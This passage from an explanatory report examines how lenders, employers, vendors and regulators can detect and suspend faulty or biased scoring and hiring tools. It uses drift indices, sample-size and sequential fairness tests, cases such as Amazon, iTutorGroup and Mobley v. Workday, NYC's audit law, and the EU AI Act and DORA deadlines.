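By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 warrants a closer look, and anything higher is a large shift. This lender's PSI is 0.13, so it should investigate. The index can't show what caused the change. A fault like the one that made the loan rule misread monthly income as yearly could raise the PSI by pushing many applicants into the low band at once, but so could a recession or a new advertising campaign that changed who applies.

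The PSI is also insensitive to faults that affect few people. An industry source told National Mortgage Professional that fewer than 4% of Equifax's mortgage scores moved by more than 10 points. Suppose a fault of about that size makes 3% of all applicants drop one band, half from high to middle and half from middle to low. The shares become 21.5%, 50% and 28.5%, and the PSI is about 0.002, roughly a fiftieth of the level that would prompt anyone to look. If as many people had moved up as down between the same bands, the PSI would have been exactly zero.

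The index also does not reveal a fault already present in the baseline. If Wells Fargo had taken its baseline after March 2010, the wrong fees would have counted as normal.

When there are few applicants, chance can also raise the PSI. With the three bands above, a large baseline and 20 applications a month, the PSI would exceed 0.1 about one month in three even if nothing were wrong. With 1,000 applications a month, it would almost never do so by chance.

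A lender can apply the same formula to each input instead of the final score. A date that had stopped updating would distort counts of recent applications more than it distorted the scores, which combine many inputs. Comparing two calculations for the same person is even more sensitive, because real changes in who applies do not affect the comparison. A lender that bought scores from two bureaus could have tracked the average gap between them and seen whether it changed after 17 March.

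### What US regulators expect of banks

The main US guidance on faulty models was a 2011 letter, SR 11-7, until the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

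The regulators describe two ways to check a model after it enters use. Ongoing monitoring tests whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. Outcomes analysis compares its outputs with what happened, which for loans means waiting to see whether borrowers repay. The regulators let each bank decide how often to monitor, and say that a good plan may include procedures for responding to problems.

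If a model performs badly, the bank may adjust its output, recalibrate it or rebuild it. The guidance has no step for taking a faulty model out of use and no time limit for any response. Its closest provision suggests limits on use or closer monitoring when a bank urgently needs a model and starts using it before validation is complete. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Act requires lenders that use high-risk systems to suspend them in some circumstances.

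The guidance also doesn't fit either fault well. Equifax is not a bank, so the guidance covers its scores only as a product that banks buy. The regulators expect banks to monitor such products and check their accuracy, but accept that a supplier may not share its code. The Wells Fargo fault may fall outside the definition of a model, which excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A tool that decides who qualifies for a modification might count as a model, but a bank could argue that adding up attorneys' fees inside it does not.

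The tool might not be a high priority even if the guidance covered it. The guidance defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences, and banks are supposed to give the most attention to models that affect large portfolios or important business decisions. For a large bank, 107 wrongful denials a year are a minor financial matter. A bank could therefore follow the guidance carefully and still check such a tool lightly, unless it also considered the harm to borrowers.

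The guidance is not binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law. They expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance doesn't cover generative or agentic AI, but KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about them.

### What borrowers lose during a suspension

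Suppose a lender receives 400 applications a day and switches off its scoring software. If staff can handle 100 a day by hand, 3,000 applications will be waiting after ten working days. For someone with a deadline to buy a house, a two-week wait can do as much damage as a refusal.

On 22 March 2022, Equifax could have withdrawn every score from the affected server. Lenders could then have bought scores from two other bureaus, and Equifax would have lost sales. The prospect of such a loss may make a company slow to issue a warning before it is sure of the fault. If lenders had had no other source, all their applicants would have had to wait so that fewer than 4% could avoid an error of more than 10 points. Withdrawing the scores would then have been worthwhile only if such an error did at least 25 times as much harm as the wait. It might for a mortgage, where the borrower can overpay for decades,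 but is unlikely to for a store card.

The fallback may also treat some people worse. For example, a faulty model might wrongly refuse 2% of qualified applicants regardless of credit history, while the lender's older scorecard wrongly refuses 6% of those with short credit histories and 1% of the rest. If one qualified applicant in ten has a short history, the older scorecard makes fewer mistakes overall, 1.5% against 2%. Yet switching to it triples the error rate for applicants with short histories, who probably include many young people and recent immigrants. Staff who decide by hand may also be biased, and their bias is harder to test for because two people can judge the same file differently.

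A lender can test the fallback on past applications before it is needed and compare the results for different groups. If the results are poor for one group, the lender can send those applicants to its most experienced staff during a suspension and use the old scorecard for everyone else.

Like the welfare agency, a bank can hold only the refusals that its loan modification software makes, and postpone the foreclosures that would follow. The delay would mainly affect the bank or the investors who own the loan, who would wait longer for their money. Some borrowers who don't qualify would run up more debt in the meantime, but a few more months of interest are much easier to put right than a house sold by mistake.

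## Hiring: discrimination that takes months to show

A rejected job applicant usually knows even less about the decision than a rejected borrower. Employers tend to write that they chose other candidates, which is true whether or not the process was fair. Applicants can't see who else applied or how the software rated them. The employer gets no warning either, because a biased screening tool can pass the usual share of applicants, and the employer can still fill every job.

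Comparing groups could reveal the bias, but employers may not have the data. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 bias audits of hiring tools, published under a New York City law. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most.

### The four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a stage of hiring. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule in US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

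If a tool passes 20% of men and 16% of women, the impact ratio is 0.8, the lowest the rule allows. If it passed only 15% of women, the ratio would be 0.75 and the tool would break the rule.

Gerchick and colleagues note that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Breaking it does not prove discrimination, and following it is not in itself a defence.

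The four-fifths rule is also an unreliable monthly check for a small employer. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply each month. If the tool passes 20% of both groups on average, one group's rate would still fall below four-fifths of the other's in about four months out of ten, by chance alone. If the true rates were 20% and 16%, this would happen in a little over half of all months, so a single month's ratio is very weak evidence of whether the tool passes men and women at different rates.

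### Fourteen months or 42 minutes

To tell a real gap from chance, the employer needs a statistical test and enough applicants. Two settings determine how many. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm if the tool is fair, here 5%. Power is the chance of detecting the gap if it is real, here 80%. If the two selection rates are p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

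where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. For rates of 20% and 16%, this gives about 1,450 men and 1,450 women.

| Applicants per group | Time to reach 1,450 | Women who miss out by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a month | 14.5 months | 58 |
| 1,000 a month | about 6 weeks | 58 |
| 50,000 a day | 42 minutes | 58 |

The last column shows the number of women who would have passed at the men's rate. As with error rates, higher throughput does not reduce this number. Even then, the test would miss the gap one time in five.

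Suppose the smallest employer would accept at most 20 such rejections. It rejects four women a month this way, so its allowable delay is five months. A single test at that point would have only a 38% chance of detecting the gap. The employer can't rely on hiring results to stay within its limit, so it has to test the tool before using it.

Smaller gaps take much longer to detect. For rates of 20% and 18%, the test needs about 6,000 applicants per group, which would take five years at 100 a month. Detection is also slow when a group is small. If only 10 applicants a month belong to an ethnic group, the employer would need nearly six years to detect a gap of four percentage points, even with unlimited data on everyone else.

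A significant result also shows only that the rates differ. The groups may differ in relevant qualifications, so someone has to compare applicants with similar qualifications and check whether the tool's criteria matter for the job. That assessment may well take longer than 42 minutes.

### Who should watch the tool

These times are a reason for monitoring by the vendor, which supplies the tool to many employers. Workday, a large vendor of hiring and personnel software, says it processed almost one million applications a day in 2024, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*. Not all of its customers use its AI features, but a vendor of that size could collect enough data in hours, while a single employer might need years.

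But pooled data can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose a vendor has 100 customers of equal size, and only one has a gap, because it set its passing score badly. Across all customers, the women's rate falls from 20% to 19.96%. Detecting this would take about 16 million applicants per group, or over ten months at 50,000 per group a day. If the vendor tested that customer's results separately, it would have the 1,450 applicants per group it needs in three days.

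Testing each customer separately produces more false alarms. At the 5% level, the vendor would wrongly suspect about five of the 100 customers even if the tool were fair everywhere. It could use a stricter level of 0.05% for each customer, which would lengthen detection from three days to about a week, but fewer false alarms seem worth that delay.

The vendor should monitor results for each customer and pooled across customers. The employer has to supply data the vendor can't see, such as interview results, final offers and, where applicants have given it, demographic information. The employer decides how to use the scores, so it should have the authority to suspend the tool without waiting for the vendor to agree that something is wrong.

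### Looking every month

The sample-size formula assumes that the employer waits for 1,450 applicants per group and then tests once. An employer worried about bias would rather test every month and act on the first significant result, but each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. If the tool is fair and the employer tests all its accumulated data at the 5% level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five tests and about 20% after twelve, and it approaches 100% if the employer keeps testing indefinitely.

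Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that allows the auditor to look after every decision and stop at any time. It works like a series of bets against the tool's fairness:

1. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Before each pair of decisions, one about a man and one about a woman, the auditor chooses how much of the stake to bet that the man will do better.
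3. If only the man passes, the stake grows. If only the woman passes, it shrinks, and if both get the same result, it stays the same.
4. If the stake reaches 20, the auditor concludes that the tool is unfair.

If the tool is fair, the bets have no expected profit. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the stake has at most a 1/20, or 5%, chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor looks. To limit the chance of a false alarm to 1%, the auditor would set the target at 100.

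If the auditor always bets a tenth of the stake, the stake is multiplied by 1.1 when only the man passes and by 0.9 when only the woman does. With selection rates of 20% for men and 16% for women, only the man passes in 16.8% of pairs and only the woman in 12.8%, so the stake tends to grow. It would reach 20 after about 1,200 pairs on average, which takes a year at 100 pairs a month. The number of pairs needed varies widely by chance. Roughly one time in nine it would be fewer than 500, and about as often it would be more than 2,000.

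In practice the auditor doesn't know the best bet size or which group the tool favours. Chugg and colleagues use a rule that adjusts the size and direction of each bet as results come in. This loses some time at the start, while the rule is learning.

They tested the betting method on credit-default, US census and health-insurance data, and compared it with a conventional test repeated on successive batches. Without correction for repetition, the conventional test gave far more false alarms than its stated level. It sometimes detected real unfairness sooner than betting, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. A corrected version, which halved the significance level with each batch, was generally slower than betting. Betting stayed within its stated false-alarm rate and was almost always the fastest method at any given false-alarm rate.

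In another experiment, the researchers used a fair model for 400 steps and then replaced it with an unfair one. The betting test still detected the change and stayed within its false-alarm limit, but even the corrected conventional test sometimes exceeded its limit. This matters for hiring because a vendor's update can make a fair tool unfair overnight. However, none of the data came from hiring, and the researchers didn't compare betting with other sequential tests.

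Unlike the CUSUM test, which sets the average time between false alarms, the betting test limits the chance of ever having one. An employer that considers a gap of one percentage point too small to matter can build that tolerance into the test, but would then wait longer to detect larger gaps.

### Amazon and iTutorGroup: bias without a large sample

Some bias can be found with very little data. Of the three best-known cases, one began when developers inspected a model, another when an applicant tried a different birth date, and the third when another applicant noticed the time of an email.

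| Case | Onset | Discovery | Stop | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's recruiting model | Development began in 2014 | 2015, by Amazon | By early 2017 | Press report; Amazon denied that recruiters used the tool to evaluate candidates |
| iTutorGroup's age cut-offs | 2020 | March 2020, by an applicant | By the 2023 settlement at the latest | EEOC allegation, settled without a court finding |
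| Mobley v. Workday | Disputed; the age claim covers applications since September 2020 | Suit filed in February 2023 | None ordered by August 2026 | Allegation, still in court |

Reuters reported in October 2018, citing people familiar with the project, that Amazon had trained its hiring model on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the model did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges.

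Engineers made the model neutral towards those terms, but they could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways. The model also favoured verbs that appeared more often on men's CVs, such as "executed". Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the model often recommended unqualified people.

Engineers could detect the bias by inspecting the terms the model used, without waiting for hundreds of women to be rejected. Verifying a fix was harder than detecting the bias, because even after removing a word, engineers would have to show that no combination of other words stood in for sex. It is also unclear how much harm the model did. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, while Reuters' sources said that recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone.

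iTutorGroup, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China, had a much cruder fault. The EEOC alleged that in 2020 the company programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant who had given her real birth date was rejected. She applied again with a later birth date and otherwise identical details, and received an offer of an interview.

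Her two applications were better evidence than hundreds of unrelated ones would have been, because they differed only in birth date. Without such a pair, someone who could see all the results would still have noticed an absolute cut-off quickly. If a tool passed older applicants at the same 20% rate as equally qualified younger ones, the chance of 14 older applicants in a row failing would be below 5%.

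Vendors can run such paired tests on thousands of invented applications before releasing a tool. The tests only detect bias related to details the tester thinks to change, so swapping first names would have missed the Amazon tool's penalty for attending a women's college. Applicants who run the tests themselves may also break an employer's terms of use.

The EEOC sued in May 2022, more than two years after the second application. iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and settled in August 2023 for $365,000. The EEOC said the software had rejected more than 200 qualified people because of their age. The EEOC's announcements don't include the date the company removed the cut-offs, but iTutorGroup had stopped hiring tutors in the United States by the time of the settlement.

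### Mobley v. Workday: an allegation in its fourth year

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected each time. He began to suspect that a machine was involved when a rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. The hour suggested that software had sent the email, but he couldn't tell from it why he had been rejected or whether a younger or white applicant would have fared better.

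Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, says that some rejections wrongly stated that she lacked a minimum requirement (ITPro, *‘The claims in the suit are false’*). If she is right, staff could have confirmed the mistake by reading one application. Applicants need a specific reason for rejection to spot and report this kind of mistake.

Mobley sued in February 2023. His main argument is disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than others even if nobody intended it. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She found that Workday was not an employment agency, but that the law might still treat it as an agent of the employers.

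In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants can join. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the standard at this stage is low and that the court usually applies a stricter one after the parties have exchanged evidence. According to BriefGlance's *AI on Trial* (2026), the collective covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020, and they had until 7 March 2026 to join.

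Workday has also challenged the age claim, arguing in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a position two federal appeals courts have taken (HR Dive). According to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, an order of 6 March 2026 changed little. On 22 June, Lin let most of the challenged claims under California law and federal disability law go ahead, and dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds (Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026)).

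No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. The judge has ruled only that the allegations are substantial enough to examine. Workday calls the claims false and says that its customers control their own hiring decisions and that its tools consider only job qualifications.

The lawsuit has nevertheless lasted three and a half years without establishing whether there is any discrimination to stop. If Workday's records include applicants' ages, or enough information to estimate them, a day's data could probably show whether older applicants pass less often. The parties would still have to argue about qualifications, who made each decision, and the law.

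### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* is meant to uncover bias without waiting for a lawsuit. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

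In principle, a yearly audit should reveal bias within about a year of its start, but it can miss the bias, especially when there are few applicants. With a year's data, the employer with 100 applicants per group a month would have a 72% chance of detecting the gap between 20% and 16%. An employer with 20 per group a month would have only a 21% chance.

Detection can take much longer than a year, because the law limits the audit's age but not the age of its data. Employers may choose which period to examine as long as they explain the choice. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 audits that appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones. Bias that began just after that period would stay hidden until at least the 2025 audit. They also found 2024 audits for only 13 of the 25 reports they had collected for 2023.

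The audit also doesn't have to reflect the employer's own hiring. An employer may rely on pooled data from several companies if it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. One audit used randomly generated scores, so it couldn't detect anything about the tool.

Missing data weakens the results further. More than half of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Under the extreme assumption that all applicants of unknown race or sex belonged to the group in question, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If those applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%. DCWP's guide to the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), does not let auditors infer missing race or sex from other information.

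The audits can also measure selection at the wrong cutoff. For a tool that gives scores, auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other score above the median, so the published audit reports an impact ratio of 0.85, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, the ratio of the groups' interview rates is about 0.66, which violates the rule.

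DCWP's guide confirms that the law does not require employers to suspend a tool, or take any other particular action, when an audit shows a disparity, although other discrimination laws still apply. New York State strengthened one of these in December 2025 by writing disparate impact into its human rights law. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that an employer that keeps using a tool after a bad audit takes a legal risk. The employer would need to show that the tool is related to the job and necessary, and that no less discriminatory practice would do. This risk gives employers a reason to stop using a tool after a bad audit, but also a reason to avoid examining their tools too closely.

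The employer, not the vendor, must obtain the audit, although the vendor may arrange one for its customers. The law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so even a perfectly enforced audit would not have tested for iTutorGroup's age cut-offs and would not settle the age claim against Workday.

Enforcement has been flawed. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never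 reached the agency.

Gerchick and colleagues found published audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. But the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily, for instance by giving it more weight than any other criterion. Employers make that judgement themselves, so an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a more aggressive agency with a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. The article names Local Law 144 among the laws DCWP enforces but cites no case under it.

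### Stopping in the middle of a hiring round

Suppose an employer discovers the bias after its tool has screened 600 of 1,000 applicants for a set of jobs. Switching the tool off and having staff read the remaining 400 applications would prevent new biased decisions but leave the tool's earlier decisions in place. It would also hold applicants for the same jobs to two different standards. Having staff read all 1,000 applications would be fairer. At five minutes each, this would take 83 hours, or about a week's work for two people.

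A bank with a faulty lending tool can hold the refusals for review and let the approvals go ahead, because one customer's loan rarely prevents another's. An employer with a faulty hiring tool has to hold its job offers as well as the rejections. If it keeps interviewing the people who passed, they may fill the jobs before anyone has reviewed the rejections.

During a pause, good candidates may accept other jobs, and people who are out of work wait longer for an answer. A few days are usually manageable, and New York City already requires a similar pause when an employer wants to withdraw an offer because of a criminal record. Under rules that took effect on 30 October 2026, the employer must give the applicant at least five business days to respond and may not permanently fill the job in the meantime, according to National Law Review's *New York City's Amended Rules for Background Checks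 Law Take Effect* (2026). The EU AI Act's duty to suspend high-risk systems will also cover hiring tools.

### Reconsidering the people the tool rejected

If the tool had screened 500 men and 500 women, it would have passed 100 men and 80 women and rejected 820 people. About 20 more women would have passed at the men's rate, but no one can tell from the statistics which ones. The employer could reread only the women's applications, but treating applicants differently by sex may itself break the law. Rereading all 820 rejected applications would take 68 hours and might also turn up men the tool had wrongly rejected.

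Reviewers should not know which applicants the tool rejected, since they might defer to its decision. Mixing in some applications that passed would help hide the tool's decisions and would show whether the reviewers' standard matches the one the employer used before. The employer can then invite the newly successful applicants to interview without withdrawing any earlier invitations.

Once the jobs are filled, the employer can do much less to repair the harm. If one in ten of the people who pass screening gets a job, about two women lost a job because of the bias, and nobody can tell which two. The employer can invite everyone it wrongly screened out to join the next hiring round, or compensate the whole group. iTutorGroup's settlement averaged less than $1,825 per person the EEOC said it had rejected because of age, which is probably less than a lost job is worth.

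Either remedy requires the applications, the scores, and the tool's version and passing mark on each date. If the employer deletes rejected applications after 12 months but takes 14.5 months to detect a gap, it will no longer be able to find the first people the gap harmed.

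## The EU AI Act's duties to suspend and report

New York's audit law lets an employer keep using a hiring tool after a bad audit. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will require employers and lenders to suspend some systems once they have reason to think people's rights are at risk. It sets no deadline in hours or days for the suspension. Most of its numerical deadlines after an incident are for reporting the incident to the authorities.

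### Which systems the duties cover

The duties apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* lists eight areas of use that can put a system in this class, including employment and essential private services. Software that sifts CVs falls under employment. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is also high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

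The Act divides these duties between a provider, usually the company that develops the system, and a deployer, the organisation that uses it. A vendor of hiring tools is a provider, and its customers are deployers. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an employer can also become a provider, and so take on both sets of duties, by building an AI agent to sift CVs, using a general-purpose chatbot to sift them, or putting its own brand on a vendor's tool.

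The Act may not cover some harmful software. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an AI system "infers" from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. iTutorGroup's age cut-offs and Wells Fargo's calculation of attorneys' fees were apparently fixed rules written by people, so a company could argue that such software does not infer how to produce its outputs.

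Content moderation falls mainly under the Digital Services Act, and automated trading has its own market rules. Where AI is part of a very large platform, regulators start with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act requires, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). This regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to systems whose makers could foresee such images but did not put reasonable safeguards in place. It covers only images that show intimate parts or sexually explicit acts, so it would not apply to many of Grok's pictures of people in swimwear.

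### What starts and ends each clock

| Duty | Who must act | What starts the clock | Time allowed | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the system stoppable (Article 14) | Provider | No clock | Before sale or first use | People can halt the system safely |
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it (Article 20) | Provider | Reason to consider that it breaks the Act | "Immediately" | The system complies or is out of use |
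| Inform others of a risk (Article 26) | Deployer | Reason to consider that normal use may create a risk | "Without undue delay" | The provider or distributor and the authority know |
| Suspend use (Article 26) | Deployer | The same | None stated | Use stops |
| Report a serious incident (Article 73) | Provider | Awareness of the incident, or an established causal link if that comes first | Immediately after the link, and at most 15, 10 or 2 days after awareness | The authority has a report, which may be incomplete |

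The first duty applies before any incident. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". A hiring tool that stopped scoring new applicants but kept sending queued rejections would hardly be in a safe state. The article doesn't limit how long the halt may take.

A button also doesn't help if the person watching the system isn't allowed to press it. The European Commission's *Article 26* therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The lender's analyst had to wait for the head of lending, so would probably not qualify.

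Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider must act once it considers, or has "reason to consider", that its system does not comply with the Act. A provider that left an alert unread for a week could therefore still be late. But this duty depends on a breach of the Act, and a gap between men's and women's selection rates doesn't prove one, because the vendor might have carried out every bias check the Act requires and still missed the gap.

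Article 20 has a second trigger for such cases. Once the provider becomes aware that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must immediately investigate and inform the authorities. The risk alone doesn't oblige the provider to switch the system off. Even when the system breaks the Act, the provider may repair it instead of disabling it, and the article doesn't require a stop during the repair. Repairing a live system can go badly, as it did at Knight.

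The provider must also tell its deployers about the breach and what it is doing to fix it. Lenders first heard about Equifax's wrong scores about 58 days after the company opened its investigation. A similar delay under Article 20 would be hard to defend if the fault breached the Act's accuracy requirements.

Under Article 26, deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to consider that using it as instructed "may" present a risk. They don't have to confirm the fault first, so the article in effect requires a provisional stop. Deployers "shall, without undue delay, inform" the provider and the authority, "and shall suspend" the system. Read literally, "without undue delay" applies only to informing. A court would probably expect a prompt suspension anyway, since a late one would defeat the purpose, but the article doesn't specify how prompt it must be or when the deployer may resume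 use.

### The 15-, 10- and 2-day reports

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool would be such a breach.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or of the deployer becoming aware "where applicable". The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or what the Act calls a widespread infringement. Within these limits, the provider must report immediately once it establishes that its system caused the incident or that a causal link is reasonably likely.

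Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the definition of a widespread infringement, a breach that harms the collective interests of individuals. Broadly, the breach must affect people in at least two other EU countries, or the same operator must be committing it in at least three at once. A vendor with customers across Europe could therefore have two days to report a biased tool, rather than the 15 days a vendor with customers in a single country would have.

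After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This favours switching the system off over a hurried repair, because switching it off keeps the evidence intact.

The Act required the Commission to publish guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. A draft followed on 26 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that under the draft, a deployer may treat a provider as unreachable if it hasn't answered within 24 hours. The deployer then takes over the provider's reporting duties. Guidance could also help with applying the threshold for a serious incident uniformly, which *AI incident notification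 in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies as difficult.

### A vendor finds a gap on day 0

Suppose a vendor's tool screens 500 men and 500 women a day for employers in one EU country, and passes 20% of the men but 16% of the women. If women passed at the men's rate, about 20 more of them would pass each day. On day 0 the vendor learns of the gap and concludes that it is probably unlawful discrimination.

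| Latest day | Who must act | What they must do | Women who have missed out since day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No number ("immediately") | Vendor | Investigate, inform the authority, and correct or disable the tool and tell employers if it breaks the Act | 20 more each day |
| No number | Employers | Inform the vendor and the authority, and suspend the tool, once they have reason to suspect a risk | 20 more each day |
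| 15 | Vendor | Report a serious incident | 300 |
| 22 | Authority | Take "appropriate measures", within 7 days of the report | 440 |
| 43 | Vendor | Obey an order to correct or withdraw the tool | 860 |

The last row assumes that the authority issues its order on day 22 and allows the longest period it can. The text at artificialintelligenceact.eu sets this at 15 working days, or less if other product law requires it. This is the only deadline for correcting a fault that is given in days, and it starts only after an authority has evaluated the system and found a breach. The excerpts of the Act that govern the evaluation set no time limit for it, so the deadline could easily fall on day 100 instead of day 43.

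A vendor that left the tool running until day 43 would have broken the duty to act immediately if the tool breached the Act. But an authority would have to prove that, and the vendor could reply that it had spent the time working out whether its software or the employers' passing marks caused the gap. Showing that a report was missing on day 16 would take much less argument.

The vendor can also dispute when the 15 days began. It might say that it knew only of a statistic on day 0 and became aware of a serious incident on day 10, after comparing equally qualified applicants. The deadline would then be day 25. But if the comparison also showed that the tool probably caused the discrimination, the report would be due immediately, on day 10.

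The response may take longer if the vendor also developed the general-purpose AI model inside its tool. Under the Omnibus, the European Commission's AI Office then supervises the tool and receives the report. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. At 20 women a day, about 2,400 more would miss out over four months.

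None of these deadlines includes the time it takes to detect the harm. The Act tries to shorten that delay by requiring employers to monitor their tools and tell applicants when they are subject to one, so someone in Derek Mobley's position would not have to guess whether a tool was used. The Omnibus also lets employers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to check for bias, under strict conditions, but it doesn't require them to check.

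Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but a small employer may need more than a year to detect a difference between rates of 20% and 16%.

### When the duties begin

Articles 14, 20 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, credit scoring and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

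Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus didn't change its start date of 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats Article 73 as already in force for AI in certain regulated products. A hiring vendor probably has nothing to report yet, because the rules that classify its tool as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

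Many tools will stay exempt even after the duties take effect. A system on the market before the start date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, however, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers the whole product line, so a vendor that sold its tool to one employer in November 2027 could sell the same version to a hundred others in 2029 without taking on the new duties.

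This gives vendors a reason to leave old tools alone, because removing a bias could end the exemption if it required a major redesign. But an old tool could start to discriminate without any change to its design if the mix of job applicants changed.

### DORA: deadlines in hours

EU financial firms already have much shorter reporting deadlines under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and covers failures of their computer systems. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301 normally requires a firm to send a first notification within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

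Under DORA, a bank that noticed a failure at 09:00 on a Monday and classified it as major at 15:00 would have to notify its regulator by 19:00. The AI Act's ordinary limit is 15 days, while even DORA's longer limit is 24 hours. The limits differ partly because the regulators want different information. A bank can usually tell within hours that its payments have stopped, but it may take weeks to establish that a scoring model discriminates.

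DORA's deadlines, though measured in hours, are for reporting incidents. It also requires firms to have procedures for containing incidents, but it sets no deadline for switching off a faulty model, so a bank could notify its regulator at 19:00 and keep using the model all week.

The AI Act and DORA can overlap. Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers that already have equivalent reporting duties to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Latham & Watkins give critical infrastructure covered by the EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity directive as an example. If DORA's duties also count as equivalent, a bank that built its own scoring tool would report corrupted data under DORA and discrimination under the AI Act. Banks that use high-risk systems can meet the AI Act's monitoring duty by following financial rules on internal governance. That exception mentions only monitoring, so the duty to suspend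 probably still applies to them.

### Should the law set a deadline for stopping?

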